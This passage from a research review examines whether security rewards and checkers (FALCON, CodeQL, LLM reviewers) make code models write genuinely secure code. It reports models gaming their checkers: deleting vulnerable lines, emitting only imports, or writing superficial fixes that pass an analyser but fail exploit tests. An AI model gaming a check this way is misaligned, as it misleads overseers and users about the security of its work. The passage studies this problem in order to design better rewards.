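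The held-out tasks may involve the same weaknesses as the training tasks. The researchers do not describe separating the 655 and 164 tasks by weakness type, and both sets come from one collection of Python exercises. So although the experiment is a strong test for overfitting to the checker, it provides almost no evidence about overfitting to the weakness list. The final scores also can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio, because they rank the rewards without measuring each one's gain over the untrained model.

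FALCON has an advantage over the other checkers in this comparison because it runs the program, as the held-out tests do, and so relies on the same sort of evidence. The researchers wrote its 21 rules from MITRE's descriptions without consulting any benchmark's tests, which makes direct copying unlikely. A comparison using expert review would help show whether the gain extends beyond flaws that a short test can expose.

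### Checkers that mislead a model during repair

A misleading checker can also cause problems without any training. In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini write programs for CWEval and revise them over five rounds in response to one of four checkers. They measured the real change with CWEval's own tests, which neither the model nor the checkers had access to. Both columns are in percentage points.

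| Source of feedback | Increase in code that the checker judged secure | Change in the secure-and-functional rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model writing full security tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL was little help, but the small improvement it measured was real. Ratings from the language model that read the code were more misleading, since they showed a 16-point improvement when there was none overall. The overall result combines large changes in opposite directions. The secure-and-functional rate rose from 64% to 88% in Python, a net gain of six tasks, and fell from 67% to 48% in C++, a net loss of four.

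The last checker used the same kind of attacking model as FALCON but also had it predict the correct output for each hostile input. If the prediction was wrong, a correct program failed the test and GPT-5.4-mini had to change it unnecessarily. This may be why the real score fell slightly.

### Audits of earlier methods

Two groups have audited older ways of making models write secure code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, examined SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no more weaknesses. None of these methods uses reinforcement learning with a security reward, so the audit can show how misleading a checker's score is but not how a model behaves when it is trained against a checker.

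The researchers used CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose tests cover both functionality and security. Across the three methods, CodeQL found no flaw in 65% to 99% of the expected answers, but only 3% to 13% passed the tests. Between 37% and 60% did not work at all. CodeQL's figures were 7 to 22 times the share of answers that passed the tests.

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which should count an answer only if it passes the tests, two analysers and a language model's review. The rates on this measure are 7% to 16%, and every method's rate is higher than its rate for the tests alone. Adding conditions can't increase the number of answers that meet them all, so the stricter figures must be wrong or measure something else. The reported rates for altered prompts, 3% to 17%, have the same problem at the upper end.

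This audit gives no secure-and-functional rate for the same models without the security methods. The models are old and fairly weak, so they might have scored just as badly without them. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, by Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), does compare methods with the base models, measuring security and functionality on the same answers. It covers the same three methods and a technique, also called CodeGuard+, that steers a model toward secure code as it writes. On this joint measure, many of the methods did worse than the base model.

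Dai and colleagues found that the methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite first wrote a working program with three path traversal flaws. With CodeGuard+, it wrote only the import statements and the function's opening line, which an analyser would not flag.

They also found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In their example, a program runs a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands, which they count as command injection. But the task had asked for a program that runs a supplied script, so it is debatable whether the flaw is in the code or the request. Some disagreements between checkers may come from unclear requirements like this one.

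In a later critical review, *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) question whether the gains in this field reflect security reasoning or pattern matching that hides vulnerabilities. The audits don't settle this, because neither separates weaknesses the models were trained on from new ones. Other results suggest that models can overfit even without being trained on a reward. For example, one Qwen model's vulnerability count rose after supervised fine-tuning on secure code.

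### Learned detectors on unfamiliar code

A vulnerability reward model could catch some weaknesses that an analyser misses, because it doesn't depend on hand-written rules. But it learns from a limited set of examples, so it may fail on unfamiliar code. If it does, the code model trained on its outputs gets poor feedback on the tasks where transfer matters.

Pahwa and colleagues tested this with reviewers trained on a single TypeScript application. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes the reviewer flags and the share of clean changes it passes. Guessing gives 50% on this measure.

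| Reviewer | New changes to the training application | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Trained against adapting attackers | 87.0% | 64.8% |

The transfer ratio for detection is 0.27 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.35 for training against attackers. Roughly a third or less of the improvement carried over to the new applications, which are written in Go, PHP and Elixir, so the language changed as well as the project. The reviewer scored only 1.6 points lower on unseen files from the training application, which suggests that it had learned more than individual files but relied heavily on features of that application or language.

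Results were lower still when reviewers had to find a vulnerability in a whole project and locate both where an attack enters and where it takes effect. On a benchmark of 172 published vulnerabilities, a 9-billion-parameter model found 7 without training, 10 after supervised fine-tuning and 23 after training against attackers on seven applications.

To estimate how useful a checker would be in training, suppose that code gets a reward of 1 if the checker passes it and 0 if the checker flags it. The average advantage of secure code over insecure code is then

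$$
\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{secure}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{insecure}] = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{insecure}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{secure})
$$

The difference is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a random one. The next table applies this formula to the published error rates. The last three rows come from the FALCON paper's own comparison on CWEval. For the two sets of code graded by running exploits, "secure" means the exploit failed.

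| Checker and code | Insecure code flagged | Secure code flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL and Joern on models' code in real projects | 60% | 27% | 0.33 |
| Static analyser on planted weaknesses | 95% | 18% | 0.77 |
| Reviewer trained against attackers, familiar application | 84% | 10% | 0.74 |
| Same reviewer, unseen applications | 53% | 10% | 0.43 |
| CodeQL on CWEval | 34% | 18% | 0.16 |
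| GPT-5.2 reading the code on CWEval | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| FALCON's fixed rules on CWEval | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

Real checkers make the same mistakes repeatedly. An analyser that always accepts the faulty `../` replacement gives it the same reward as a proper fix, and the faulty version may be easier for the model to write. If the mistakes were random, a checker that accepted secure code only slightly more often than insecure code would slow training down but still reward secure code more on average. A checker's average performance is also a poor guide to any one weakness, since it can be excellent on SQL injection and useless on missing permission checks.

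FALCON's 0.95 is too optimistic as an estimate for training because the researchers gave its rules the attacks from CWEval. The figure therefore measures how well the rules recognise a successful attack once somebody has found it. In training, FALCON relied on a fixed set of probes that Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, wrote after reading the untrained model's answers. Those probes may miss new mistakes as the trained model's code changes, and the researchers acknowledge that reusing them may encourage specialisation.

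### Better rewards and broader tasks

Exploit-based rewards are the most obvious answer to overfitting to the checker, and the six-reward experiment supports them, but how well they work depends on the attacker. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, FALCON reported violations in 20% of the tasks when it used one probe per CWEval target and in 40% when it used 10 to 20. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose only from 14% to 17%, so more probes do not make up for a weak attacker.

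Running the code does less to prevent overfitting to the weakness list. FALCON's 21 rules correspond to 33 CWE numbers. Pahwa and colleagues note that each of their exploits confirms only the type of weakness it targets, so they had to choose the types before training began. Weaknesses that take several steps to exploit, or that several separate changes create together, don't affect the reward.

Not telling the attacker which weakness to look for can widen its search. In FALCON, giving GPT-5.4 the correct weakness for each task hardly changed its success rate (26%, compared with 27% without the hint) but cut the number of weakness types it tried from 65 to 31. Giving it the wrong weakness lowered its success rate to 17%. SecCoderX's reward model, by contrast, was slightly more accurate when given the weakness. It has to reach a single verdict on the code, whereas an attacker can try several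 ideas and keep whatever works.

Adding a second checker to FALCON, either REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM, raised the held-out score by 2 to 9 points, but combining those two without FALCON was no better than using REAL's analyser alone. This is likely because REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM both assess code without running it, so the same superficial fix could pass both. FALCON gives full security credit whenever its probes find nothing, but a checker that reads the code can still flag a problem in those cases. The researchers did not test this explanation.

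Averaging still gives half of the security credit to deceptive code that satisfies the analyser but fails the exploit test. Requiring code to pass both checkers would remove that credit, but it would also penalise a secure program whenever either checker raised a false alarm. By the figures above, that could happen often with an analyser.

Broadening the training tasks is the more direct remedy for overfitting to the weakness list. When Pahwa and colleagues expanded training from one application to seven and added five weakness types, the reviewer's accuracy on unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of the improvement was in detecting broken authorisation, which rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. But the original training list already included missing authorisation, and one of the five added types was a missing authorisation check on requests that change data. The improvement may therefore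 come from more training on a weakness already on the list, so it is not evidence of transfer to a new one.

Changing the checker or the opponent during training may also help. The reviewer reached 64.8% on unseen applications when the attackers kept adapting to it, and 60.8% when they stayed fixed. For a model that writes code, the equivalent would be to generate new attacks as its code changes. FALCON proposes this as future work. In its experiment, generating new probes at every step would have taken too many resources.
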